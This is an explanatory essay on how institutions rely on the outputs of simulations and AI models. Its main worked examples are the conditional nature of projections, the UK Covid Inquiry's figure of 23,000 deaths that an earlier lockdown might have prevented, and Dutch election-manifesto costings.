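# Deference to Model Outputs in Institutional Decision-Making

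## What does a model's output claim, and under what conditions?

To defer to a model's output is to let it settle a question instead of weighing the evidence oneself. The model may be a simulation, which is a set of equations or rules, run on a computer, that represents part of the world, such as an epidemic, an economy or the atmosphere. It may also be a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and produces text in response to a prompt. Emergency services act on weather models, central banks use economic models, and governments used epidemic models to inform decisions throughout the COVID-19 pandemic. Much of this is sensible, since few people who second-guess tomorrow's weather forecast do better than the forecast.

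A model's output holds only if certain assumptions hold, whether or not anyone has stated them. For example, a model might project that a hospital will need 400 beds in March if infections keep spreading at the present rate, the case records are complete, and the equations describe the disease well enough. A manager who hears only "The hospital will need 400 beds in March" and acts on it is still relying on all of those assumptions.

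### Forecasts, scenarios, projections and counterfactuals

The night before a flight, a mother uses a route planner to see how long the drive to the airport will take if her family leaves at noon and the motorway is clear. Those conditions are a scenario, a set of assumptions whose consequences someone works out without claiming that the assumptions are likely. The planner returns two hours and ten minutes, which is a projection, the output of a model run on a scenario. The mother expects her children and the holiday Friday traffic to cause delays, so she tells her sister to expect them at three. That is a forecast, a statement of what she expects to happen, all things considered. They arrive at half past three and miss the plane. "If we had left at eleven, we would have caught it" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different.

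The projection and the forecast differ by fifty minutes but do not contradict each other. Arriving late is evidence against the forecast, but it is evidence against the projection only if the family left at noon and the road was clear. Nobody can check the counterfactual directly, because nobody made the eleven o'clock trip.

Climate scientists' glossaries make these distinctions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a climate projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions or concentrations. The Joint Research Centre's *Climate projection* notes that the scenario rests on social and technological assumptions that "may or may not be realized". A climate prediction is an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve. Both definitions appear in the California Public Utilities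 Commission's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*. The IPCC (2014) glossary also describes baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy beyond what governments already have in force or planned, as "counterfactual constructions" and not as predictions. Unlike the family's counterfactual, these scenarios concern the future, but here too the speaker does not claim that the assumption is true.

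### What a result can depend on

The ifs behind a result come from several places:

- Input data, such as case counts, temperatures or loan records. They may be incomplete, out of date or wrong.
- Parameter values, the numbers inside the equations that someone estimated or chose, such as how many people one infected person infects.
- Model structure, the form of the equations or rules, including whatever they leave out. Structural error is error that comes from this form and not from the input values.
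- The scenario, if there is one.
- For an AI system, the prompt and the documents that the user supplied. An LLM's summary of a company's legal exposure depends on whether the contracts in the folder were all the contracts, and a differently worded question may bring a different answer.

Scenarios can matter more than everything else on the list. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2013) uses four, called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). For most of the runs, researchers set the carbon dioxide concentration in advance, reaching 421 parts per million by 2100 in the lowest pathway and 936 in the highest. Projected warming for 2081–2100, relative to the 1986–2005 average, is 0.3 to 1.7 °C in the lowest pathway and 2.6 to 4.8 °C in the highest. These ranges do not overlap, so a warming figure means little without its pathway.

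A condition can also make a result look more certain than it is. The IPCC's 2013 assessment had a narrower spread of projections for the high pathways than its previous assessment had for comparable scenarios. The IPCC explains that the new scenarios fixed concentrations rather than emissions, so the spread no longer included uncertainty about how the carbon cycle turns emissions into concentrations. The projections were instead conditional on the specified concentrations.

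### From a conditional probability to an unconditional one

Elementary probability theory shows how much the ifs can matter. Write x for the outcome of interest, and A for the proposition that the assumptions behind the result hold. A model supplies P(x|A), the probability of x given A. A decision-maker needs P(x), the probability of x with nothing given. The two are related by the law of total probability:

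P(x) = P(x|A)P(A) + P(x|not A)P(not A)

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) apply this formula to flawed arguments. They argue that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has calculated its probability given that the calculation is sound, and that no argument can fully account for the chance that it is mistaken.

Suppose a model gives a dam a 95 per cent chance of surviving the flood season, and the engineers put the probability that the model's assumptions hold at 0.7. The probability that the assumptions hold and the dam survives is 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665. The probability that the assumptions fail and the dam survives is 0.3 times the dam's chance of survival if they fail. If nobody can estimate that chance, it could be anything from 0 to 1, so this second probability lies between 0 and 0.3. The dam's overall chance of survival is therefore between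 66.5 and 96.5 per cent, and its risk of failure is between 3.5 and 33.5 per cent, compared with the model's 5 per cent.

The width of that range, 30 percentage points, is the probability that the assumptions fail. Refining the model's estimate from 95 to 95.3 percent doesn't narrow it. The top of the range is above 95 percent because a flawed model's estimate can be too low as well as too high.

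Correcting a very small probability for possible flaws in the argument behind it can raise it far more than lower it. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

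Is one in a thousand a fair guess at how often arguments fail? If anything it looks generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that the top journals get, and plenty of flawed papers never reach retraction. They split the probability that an argument is sound into three factors: that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. History has failures of each kind:

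- Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heat, a failure of theory.
- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

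Because the factors multiply, doubts that seem mild individually compound. With invented probabilities of 0.95 for the theory, 0.8 for the model and 0.92 for the calculations, P(A) is about 0.7.

Safety reports for particle accelerators prompted the paper. One influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State used an argument of about 30 steps to put an upper limit of 2 in a billion per year on the chance of a planet-destroying accident. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, over a million times the risk under study. Other researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was even lower, so the flaw did no harm, but nobody knew that during those five years. For the later Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in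 Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so the figure can only be the probability of an accident if the physics is right.

The method's weakness is that P(x|not A) is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone knows what value to give it for the collider, and that a critic could make anything frightening by choosing a high one, even dropping a pencil. They reply that no plausible mechanism leads from a pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel. That reply works for the pencil, but for an ordinary model it seems better to report the whole range, as with the dam, unless someone has evidence about what happens when the assumptions fail.

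They also say that the correction matters mainly for extreme probabilities, and that a moderate estimate might move only from 10 to 10.001 per cent. This is true when flaws are rare. But when P(A) is 0.7, a moderate estimate can change a lot, and 0.7 does not seem unfairly low for a model of an economy.

### Model-land

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes people who habitually forget A as being in model-land, a hypothetical world in which researchers test simulations against other simulations and know every imperfection of their models. People in model-land take output at face value and read frequencies among simulation runs as real-world probabilities. Thompson and Smith point out that this is equivalent to an expert judgement that the model's structure is perfect, which sets P(A) to 1 in the notation above.

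Some events cannot occur in model-land. Thompson and Smith call them "Big Surprises", and their example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Many academics and central banks relied on a family of economic models that had no financial sector, which may well have made a banking collapse impossible inside the model. In that case, treating the model's probabilities more carefully would not have helped, because they did not cover a banking collapse.

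How easily anyone can find out that A is false depends on the task. In a weather-like task, the same system makes many forecasts that can soon be compared with outcomes. A weather model that runs every six hours for five years produces about 7,300 forecasts to check. Forecasting the daily price of oil is similar. A climate-like task has no such record, because there may be only one forecast (what happens to the euro if Greece leaves?) or the outcome may arrive long after the model has gone out of use. The distinction has little to do with subject matter. Forecasting next year's GDP is climate-like because the economy and the models change so much between forecasts. In *Models and Mathematics* (2023), an interview in American Scientist, Thompson explains that because weather forecasts have a record, people know that tomorrow's is pretty good, that next week's is only indicative, and that one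 for six months ahead would be useless.

Thompson and Smith argue that being nearly right may not be enough for a climate-like model to do without a record. Under the butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions of a chaotic system grows until the forecast is worthless. Forecasters deal with this by running the model many times from slightly different starting points and treating the spread of results as a probability distribution. This works only if the equations are correct. If they are slightly off, every run has the same fault, and the distribution becomes more and more misleading even when the starting points were perfect. Thompson calls this the hawkmoth effect.

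Using several models does not clearly solve the problem of uncertainty about a model's structure. Researchers can assign probabilities to a range of values for an uncertain parameter, but nobody has a convincing way to assign probabilities to all the equations that researchers might have written. A more detailed model is also not necessarily more accurate.

Researchers disagree about how common this effect is. An earlier paper by Frigg, Smith and colleagues claimed that "only the slightest" structural error compromises a nonlinear model's ability to produce probabilities fit for decisions. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) quotes that claim and disputes how common such sensitivity is. Without a time limit, the claim looks too strong. Weather models have imperfect equations, yet their probabilities are useful for days, and Thompson and Smith themselves allow that an imperfect model may stay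 informative for quite a long time. Still, it is hard to deny that a small structural error does not guarantee a small forecast error. Learning how long a forecast stays good requires testing it, which climate-like tasks do not permit.

### The IPCC's adjustment

For climate-like tasks, the remaining option is expert judgement about the gap between model and world, and Thompson and Smith cite the IPCC as an example of doing this well. By their account, its experts gave only about a two-thirds chance that the global temperature in 2100 would fall inside the central 90 per cent range of the climate models. Scientists who had worked on those same models thus moved tens of percentage points of probability outside the models' range. Thompson and Smith add that economists tend to publish the model's range as the probability without adjusting it.

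The formula shows what such a judgement implies. Let x be "the outcome falls inside the range" and A be "the models are adequate", meaning that their 90 per cent should be taken literally. Then P(x|A) is 0.9. If P(x) is 0.66, 0.9 × P(A) cannot exceed 0.66, so P(A) is at most 0.66/0.9, or about 0.73. If the outcome would still fall inside the range half the time when the models are inadequate, P(A) is 0.4.

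However, the IPCC's wording is looser than the two-thirds figure. In the notes to its table of projections, the IPCC explains that it took the 5–95 per cent model ranges and assessed them as "likely" ranges, to account for additional uncertainties or different levels of confidence in the models. A footnote defines "likely" as a probability of 66 to 100 per cent, so 66 per cent is the lowest probability the word allows, not the IPCC's best estimate. The IPCC did downgrade the ranges somewhat, since it passed over "very likely", which means 90 to 100 per cent and would have matched the models' range at face value. But someone who believed the probability was 80 per cent could also have called the ranges "likely", and for that person the ceiling on P(A) is 0.89. The ceiling of 0.73 holds for a reader who takes two-thirds as the actual probability, though the IPCC never stated that it was.

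The IPCC gives a separate range for each pathway, so each "likely" is conditional on that pathway's concentrations. Thompson and Smith's phrase about "the actual outcome" in 2100 leaves out this condition, even though their paper is about lost conditions.

Climate projections can be partly checked against observations as the years pass. The opening chapter of the same IPCC assessment reviewed projections going back to 1990 and found that observed carbon dioxide, temperature and sea level had generally stayed well within the projected range. Recent increases in methane and nitrous oxide were smaller than the scenarios had assumed, which is evidence against those scenarios but not against the models. The agreement should raise P(A) somewhat, but it covers only about two decades of modest warming and cannot establish how well the models perform at 936 parts per million.

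### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is giving an output more weight than the evidence for it supports, or acting as though P(A) in the formula were higher than one has grounds to believe. People can do this without deciding to, for example through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking or to overlook what it fails to detect.

Giving an output too little weight is also an error. An official who ignores the dam model because it has a 30 per cent chance of resting on bad assumptions is treating P(A) as 0 when it is 0.7, which is a larger error than treating it as 1. Thompson and Smith describe work with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that decides within 72 hours of an alert whether to release money. For a heatwave in Pakistan, a reasonably confident forecast is available several days ahead, early enough for the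 charities to protect vulnerable people, and a charity that waited for certainty would waste those days. For some other hazards and regions, Thompson and Smith expect the forecast to contain almost no information, and they would have the charities decide on social, economic and practical grounds instead. Whether to use a model should depend on whether it is adequate for the purpose, and they call it "a nonsense" to use a misleading forecast because it is the best available.

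## How does a result lose its conditions on the way to a decision?

In *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report*, Baroness Hallett (2025), chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, judged how the UK's four governments made their main decisions about the pandemic. According to the executive summary, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if ministers had imposed the first national lockdown a week before its actual start on 23 March 2020. The press covered this figure heavily.

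The number of those deaths is a model's estimate for a counterfactual, since nobody could have counted them. The original paper gave a wide range around the estimate, but most of the documents that repeated the number left the range out. One of the estimate's conditions was missing even from the original paper and became known only in February 2026.

### The original estimate

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which comes from a team at Imperial College London. It divides England's population by age and simulates how people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered, with extra stages for care homes and hospital treatment. The team fitted it separately to seven regions, using records of deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, test results and antibody surveys.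 The transmission rate could change slope only on dates when policy changed. Three of these were 16 March, when the government advised people to limit their movements; 23 March, when it announced the lockdown; and 25 March, when the lockdown was in full effect.

Once the model reproduced the epidemic reasonably well, the team reran it with different lockdown dates. Locking down one week earlier reduced estimated deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 15,900 to 38,400. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, given the model and the data.) Locking down one week later raised the estimate to 132,800.

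The 23,000 is 48,600 minus 25,600. Subtracting the two ends of the interval instead gives between 10,200 and 32,700 fewer deaths, a reduction of 21 to 67 per cent. This range is rough because it treats the 48,600 as exact when it is also an estimate, but it gives an idea of how much uncertainty someone leaves out by quoting 23,000 alone.

The interval also does not cover structural error. Knock and colleagues did not represent individual households or infections that patients caught in hospital, and they ignored transmission between regions. Their model underestimated care home deaths in some regions. They also warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had brought its autumn measures forward too. The estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths therefore applies only to the period up to July, not to the whole pandemic.

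An earlier version of the same work shows how far the results could move. Knock, Whittles and Lees (2020), in *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, estimated a fall in first-wave deaths from 36,700 to 15,700, with an interval of 8,900 to 26,800. That reduction of 21,000 is close to the later version's 23,000 only because both totals rose by a similar amount between versions. The proportional reduction fell from 57 to 47 per cent, and the earlier best estimate of 15,700 lies just outside the later interval.

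### What Ferguson told the Inquiry

Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist and one of the paper's senior authors, had made a similar claim before either version of the paper existed. In June 2020 he told a House of Commons committee that acting a week earlier might have halved the deaths up to that date. The headline of the Independent's *Coronavirus* was similarly cautious, using the words "could have halved".

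In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) calls that claim deliberately conservative. His team's best estimate was that infections were doubling about every four days in mid-March. At that rate they would double 1.75 times in a week, so by simple arithmetic, stopping the growth a week sooner would have cut infections by about 70 per cent.

Ferguson wrote that his team had modelled "moving the lockdown of 23rd March back to 16th March" and estimated that this would have reduced deaths up to the end of November 2020 by 48 per cent. He cited the paper but did not repeat its uncertainty interval, and he mentioned no change other than the earlier lockdown. The paper's abstract covers only the first wave and implies a reduction of 47 per cent. The Inquiry's executive summary seems to have applied Ferguson's 48 per cent to the first wave. The error is a trivial one percentage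 point, but whoever made it probably had not noticed that the two percentages covered different periods.

### From the report to the headlines

The Inquiry released its report, summaries and announcements together on 20 November 2025, so their wording did not get stronger through slow retelling. It depended on how long the document was and who would read it:

- In the body of the report, which runs to some 800 pages, the Inquiry wrote that it is "estimated" that locking down a week earlier "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths.
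- In the executive summary, "modelling has established" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%".
- The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* both have "modelling shows", followed by "would have been approximately 23,000 fewer deaths".
- Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*, her spoken statement, said that the failure to lock down earlier "may have cost lives". In the next sentence the evidence "suggests" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%".

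None of the shorter versions gives the interval. "Would have" can be appropriate because it is the normal way to report what follows from an assumption, and a reader who knows the claim comes from a model can add the missing doubt. "Established" implies to that reader that no doubt is needed.

Journalists varied as much as the Inquiry did in how they worded the figure. The headline of The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) was that an earlier lockdown "may have saved 23,000 lives". The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* said that, according to the report, the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths". It explained further down that the report did not suggest the total toll of 227,000 would have been lower, the second-wave caveat that the Inquiry's own short summary omits. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, wrote that the delay "led to 23,000 excess deaths".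 Garden Court North, a chambers that represents bereaved families, called them "23,000 avoidable deaths" in *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes*.

Changing "there would have been fewer deaths if" to "the delay led to more deaths" removes the "if", though the two may look equivalent. A reader who sees the "if" can ask what else it includes, but the reworded sentence sounds like something a coroner recorded.

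### Two faults

Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates official statistics in the UK, wrote to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry about the executive summary. The Inquiry is outside his office's legal remit, so the letter was advice, and he stressed that he was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions. The Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page dates both his letter and the reply to 19 February 2026.

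He first objected to the loss of uncertainty. The words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how confident anyone could be in the 48 per cent. He mentioned both the interval and the broader uncertainty that comes from a model's unavoidable assumptions.

The other fault was new. When the regulator asked Ferguson what the counterfactual was, he confirmed that the team had brought forward by a week both the lockdown and the voluntary measures that the government had announced on 16 March. Humpherson acknowledged that the paper did not state this explicitly. The model's transmission rate changes on fixed policy dates, so moving the whole sequence seven days earlier may have seemed the natural way to model an earlier lockdown. But a reader of the executive summary would imagine a different history, in which the government does nothing new until 16 March and then orders people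 to stay at home.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose there are 100 new infections a day on 9 March, and that this number doubles every four days without measures (Ferguson's estimate) or every seven days under the voluntary measures (an invented figure). Suppose also that first-wave deaths are proportional to daily infections on the day the lockdown starts.

| History | Voluntary measures begin | Lockdown begins | Daily infections at lockdown | Fewer deaths |
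|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 16 March | 23 March | 673 | |
| What the team modelled | 9 March | 16 March | 200 | 70% |
| What the executive summary describes | never | 16 March | 336 | 50% |

The real model gave a smaller reduction for England, so these percentages are not estimates for that country. The order of the last two rows should still hold if the voluntary measures slowed the epidemic at all. Under the model's assumptions, bringing forward only the lockdown would therefore have prevented fewer than 23,000 deaths, but nobody in the correspondence says how many fewer.

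### The Inquiry's reply

In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and did not reflect the uncertainty inherent in all modelling. He explained that the word got in while the Inquiry was condensing a very long report into a short, accessible summary. With eight more reports to come, he promised stronger checks on the statistics in such summaries, and said the Inquiry would publish his letter beside the report.

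Connah also argued that the error left the main finding intact. Hallett had relied on all the written and oral evidence, he wrote, and the model only illustrated a broader conclusion about timing. The report accepts "the consensus of the evidence before it" that a mandatory lockdown should have come a week earlier and would have saved many thousands of lives. This seems a fair defence of the general finding, which doesn't depend on a seven-region model, because when infections double every few days, stopping the growth a week sooner saves many lives.

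The reply is weaker on the counterfactual. Connah pointed out that the paper had not made clear that it accounted for voluntary restrictions, which is true and a good excuse. He then said that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position", because the body of the report already explains that modelling is uncertain and rests on assumptions. But the 23,000 figure estimates the effect of moving two policies, and the summary presented it as the effect of moving one. A wider uncertainty interval would not correct that error.

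### Critics of the modelling

Other critics objected to the model itself. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, argued on their blog that the model depends on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading and how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions. They also argued that it mixes the effect of the law with that of people's own choices, since many people had cut their travel and contacts before 23 March. The regulator's second point supports this argument.

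Their claim that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal is weaker. It is true of the December 2020 version, but *Science Translational Medicine* published the paper in July 2021. Peer review would not settle the matter either, because reviewers, like everyone else, cannot observe what would have happened if March had gone differently.

In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021), Simon Wood and Ernst Wit rebuilt the December 2020 version of the model. They replaced its transmission rate, which could change slope only on chosen dates, with a smooth curve fitted to the data, and changed two of the assumed delays, including the incubation period. In their version, R, the average number of people each infected person infects, had probably fallen below 1 some days before the lockdown, so the epidemic was already shrinking. They concluded that the model gave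 no sound basis for estimating how many people would have died with a different lockdown date. The error they allege is in the model's structure, so the original model's credible intervals could not have revealed it. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2025), Wood, Wit and colleagues return to whether full stay-at-home orders were necessary to reverse waves of infection, with new analyses for several European countries. They also criticise epidemic models for neglecting most of the variation between individuals.

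Knock and colleagues found the opposite, that only national lockdown consistently brought R below 1, and they cite other British studies that agree. They consider it a strength that their model has to fit many kinds of data at once. Ferguson argues in his statement that stopping the epidemic required about the same fall in contacts whether people stayed at home by law or by choice. He concedes that "we will never know" whether a more voluntary approach would have been enough in the UK.

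That answer defends the claim that acting earlier would have saved lives, but not a claim about a mandatory lockdown in particular. If Wood and Wit are right, much of the benefit of acting a week sooner would have come from the voluntary measures, which the executive summary left out of its condition.

Ferguson also defends modelling in a crisis more generally, writing that when time is short, "best efforts" analysis by several groups is far better than none. This is a good reason for ministers to have looked at models in March 2020, but an executive summary was written five years later, when there was time to ask him what he had moved.

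### Scenarios mistaken for forecasts

The Inquiry had criticised ministers for a closely related mistake. Johnston quotes its finding: "Ministers failed to grasp the distinction between model-based forecasts and scenario modelling." Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that scenarios "were not meant to be predictions". Heneghan and Jefferson see a contradiction between this finding and the 23,000 figure. Ministers misread statements about the future and the Inquiry overstated one about the past, but both dropped the assumptions on which the results depended.

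Critics of modelling also drop a result's conditions. Ferguson objects to the charge that his team "predicted" 42,000 deaths in Sweden if the country did not lock down. He says the team modelled suppression, meaning any combination of rules and behaviour that brings R below 1, and that the word "lockdown" does not appear in the report. Sweden achieved suppression largely through recommendations, though more slowly than Denmark or the UK. Its lower death toll is therefore not evidence against a projection of deaths without suppression.

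### Uncertainty absorption

James March and Herbert Simon called the general process "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). People draw inferences from a body of evidence and pass on the inferences instead of the evidence. For example, a credit analyst spends two days on a company's accounts and sends her manager a rating of B. She may have hesitated for an hour between B and C, but the manager sees only the B. He has little to judge it by except his opinion of the analyst, and whoever reads his memo has even less. March and Simon noticed that this gives influence to the people who draw the inferences, since everyone after them treats those inferences as facts.

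Large organisations could not work without summaries, because analysts are there to read the accounts so that managers don't have to. A summary does harm when it omits something that would have changed the decision.

The Covid documents show this process very clearly. The paper's interval became a single figure in the summary, which Connah himself blames on condensing. The second fault is an even better example, because nobody at the Inquiry could have found the missing condition by reading the paper more carefully. The team had absorbed it before publication, and the regulator learned of it only by asking Ferguson.

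Lack of space might explain the missing interval, but it doesn't explain the choice of verbs. "Modelling suggests" is shorter than "modelling has established", and "could have" is as long as "would have". Perhaps people who write summaries feel that an inquiry is supposed to establish things, but the correspondence doesn't show why those verbs were chosen.

### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of the guidance systems in nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that doubt about a technology depends on a person's distance from the work of building and testing it. The engineers who do that work have doubts because they know what could go wrong. The most confident people are those who are committed to the system but don't produce the knowledge about it, such as the officers and officials who rely on it. Doubt is high again among outsiders who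 distrust the institution or favour a rival technology. A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough. He offered it as a sketch based on his interviews, not a measured curve.

The 23,000 figure largely fits the trough, but not completely. The modellers published a wide interval, the Inquiry wrote "established", and hostile outsiders called it speculation. But Ferguson, who is as near to the model as anyone could be, left out the interval when he described the result, and the missing condition was lost among the producers. The Inquiry, which should be in the trough, used careful language in one part of a report and careless language in another.

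Myanna Lahsen found a similar problem with the idea when she studied climate modellers in the United States. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), she argued that modellers are not reliably the best judges of their models' faults, because they spend years working with the simulation, have a stake in it, and depend on components that other people built. Some nearby scientists who worked with observations were more sceptical. People who work closely with a model may learn its weaknesses or become attached to it, and often do both.

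The Covid documents therefore only suggest a certainty trough. They also record what people wrote, whereas MacKenzie's idea is about how sure people are, and an official can write "established" despite having doubts.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Even one person working alone can lose sight of a condition, because imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning, and then asked who they thought would win. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) reports that each group thought the outcome it had imagined more likely than the other group did. A second experiment, on a college football team's coming season, gave a similar result.

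*Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (Lee Ross and colleagues, 1977) reports an experiment in which participants read a real patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide. Some knew from the start that the event was hypothetical and that nobody had any information about what the patient did next. They still judged the event they had explained to be more likely, which makes it less plausible that people took the exercise as a hint about what would happen.

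Imagining an outcome can also affect behaviour. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Larry Gregory and colleagues had householders in Arizona either hear about the benefits of cable television or imagine themselves enjoying them. When the cable company later offered a subscription, about 20 per cent of those who had heard about the benefits signed up, compared with about 47 per cent of those who had imagined them.

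Imagining an outcome does not always make it seem more likely. Ariel Levi and John Pryor found that imagining the outcome of a 1984 presidential debate did not by itself change people's predictions, but thinking of reasons for the outcome did. Steven Sherman and colleagues had students imagine catching an invented disease. This made the disease seem more likely when its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, and less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Most of these experiments used modest numbers of students and predate preregistration, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. If the effect comes mainly from reasons, a scenario from an epidemic model ought to be persuasive, since it includes a mechanism.

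Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people have to treat an outcome as true temporarily in order to explain or imagine it. This assumption affects which facts they think of and how they interpret ambiguous evidence. They have not fully dropped it when they are then asked how likely the outcome is.

Dale Griffin, David Dunning and Lee Ross came closest to testing the neglect of P(A) itself in *The Role of Construal Processes in Overconfident Predictions About the Self and Others* (1990). People predicted things such as how much they would spend in a briefly described situation, and gave a range around each guess. Their predictions depended on how they pictured the details, such as whether they imagined an expensive restaurant. The experimenters told one group to assume that its picture was exactly right. That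 group's ranges were much the same as those of people given no such instruction, as though everybody had already been assuming it. Only people who had to think up alternative pictures widened their ranges.

### The conjunction fallacy

A scenario also becomes more persuasive as it becomes more detailed, though each added detail can only make it less probable. The probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the probability that one of them does:

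P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination to be more probable than one of its parts. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

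In another of their experiments, closer to policy work, they asked professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group gave a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average probability of 0.14 per cent. The other group gave a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension an average of 0.47 per cent. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, so the two together seemed over three times as probable as the suspension alone, even though they were less probable.

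Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig objected that people may not take "probable" in its mathematical sense, and that far fewer commit the conjunction fallacy when the question is about frequencies (of 100 people like Linda, how many are bank tellers?). Tversky and Kahneman had also found fewer errors with frequency questions. Hertwig and Kahneman later ran a joint experiment with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but still disagreed about what the results meant. When Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2021, neither frequencies nor clearer wording eliminated the error. The fallacy is therefore real, but how often people commit it depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

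The Covid documents don't show that any of these habits of mind were at work. Witnesses and officials spent months going over what an earlier lockdown would have done, and in laboratory experiments that kind of exercise raised people's confidence. But nobody asked the witnesses or officials, before or after those months, how probable they thought the 23,000 figure was.

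## How does a model come to define the problem?

A town wants to do something about a crowded road and uses a traffic model to find which of three plans for widening it would save drivers the most time. The model may well give the right answer, but the town has already accepted that driving time is what matters and that the choice is between three ways of widening the road. Noise does not appear in the results because the model has no variable for it. Nobody considers opening the school half an hour later, because the model treats the number of trips at each hour as fixed.

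A model can therefore affect a decision before it produces any numbers, and even if all its numbers are right. Stating the conditions of the result more carefully would not help much, because nobody reading "if traffic grows by 2 per cent a year" would be prompted to think about the school.

### How the Dutch cost election manifestos

The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), the Dutch government's forecasting agency, has calculated the costs and economic effects of parties' election plans since 1986. The first edition covered three parties in 25 pages, and the twelfth, *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* ("Choices Charted", 2025), covers ten parties in 308 pages.

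CPB begins with a baseline, its estimate of what will happen if policy stays the same. Each party submits a list of measures through a contact person at the bureau. Staff check roughly whether each measure is lawful and workable, and estimate its direct effect on the budget. They then run the whole package through several models. Saffier represents the Dutch economy, Mimosi calculates households' purchasing power, and Micsim estimates how many hours people would choose to work. Where staff think a model is unreliable, they use their judgement to adjust its output. CPB publishes the parties' results side by side, some as figures and some as arrows on a five-point scale. *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022), the bureau's own evaluation of the 2021 election edition, reports that CPB processed 1,457 measures in three months.

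Each result is a projection that assumes a single party gets everything it wants. CPB mostly ignores how hard the plans would be to carry out, although it expects that completing all of them within one term of government would be difficult and sometimes impossible. It therefore tells readers not to treat the results as forecasts.

### What the costing counts

In the 2025 baseline, health spending rises by €16.1 billion between 2027 and 2030. Under the plans of the VVD, a right-wing liberal party, it rises by €6.4 billion. CPB presents this as an increase of €6.4 billion in the chapter that compares the parties, and as a cut of €9.7 billion relative to the baseline in the chapters on individual parties. A higher baseline makes more plans count as cuts, and several of the people whom Overvest and colleagues interviewed thought that the baseline for health spending was too high.

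CPB has also changed what it counts. Some interviewees complained that the 2021 edition included the cost of education and science but not the possible benefits. The 2025 edition has an arrow for human capital, meaning people's knowledge and skills, and it points up for four parties that would spend more on education. The 2021 edition would have shown fewer benefits from the same plan. Interviewees also mentioned health measures whose effects an earlier CPB study had listed as unknown. The costing counted their effect on the budget as zero.

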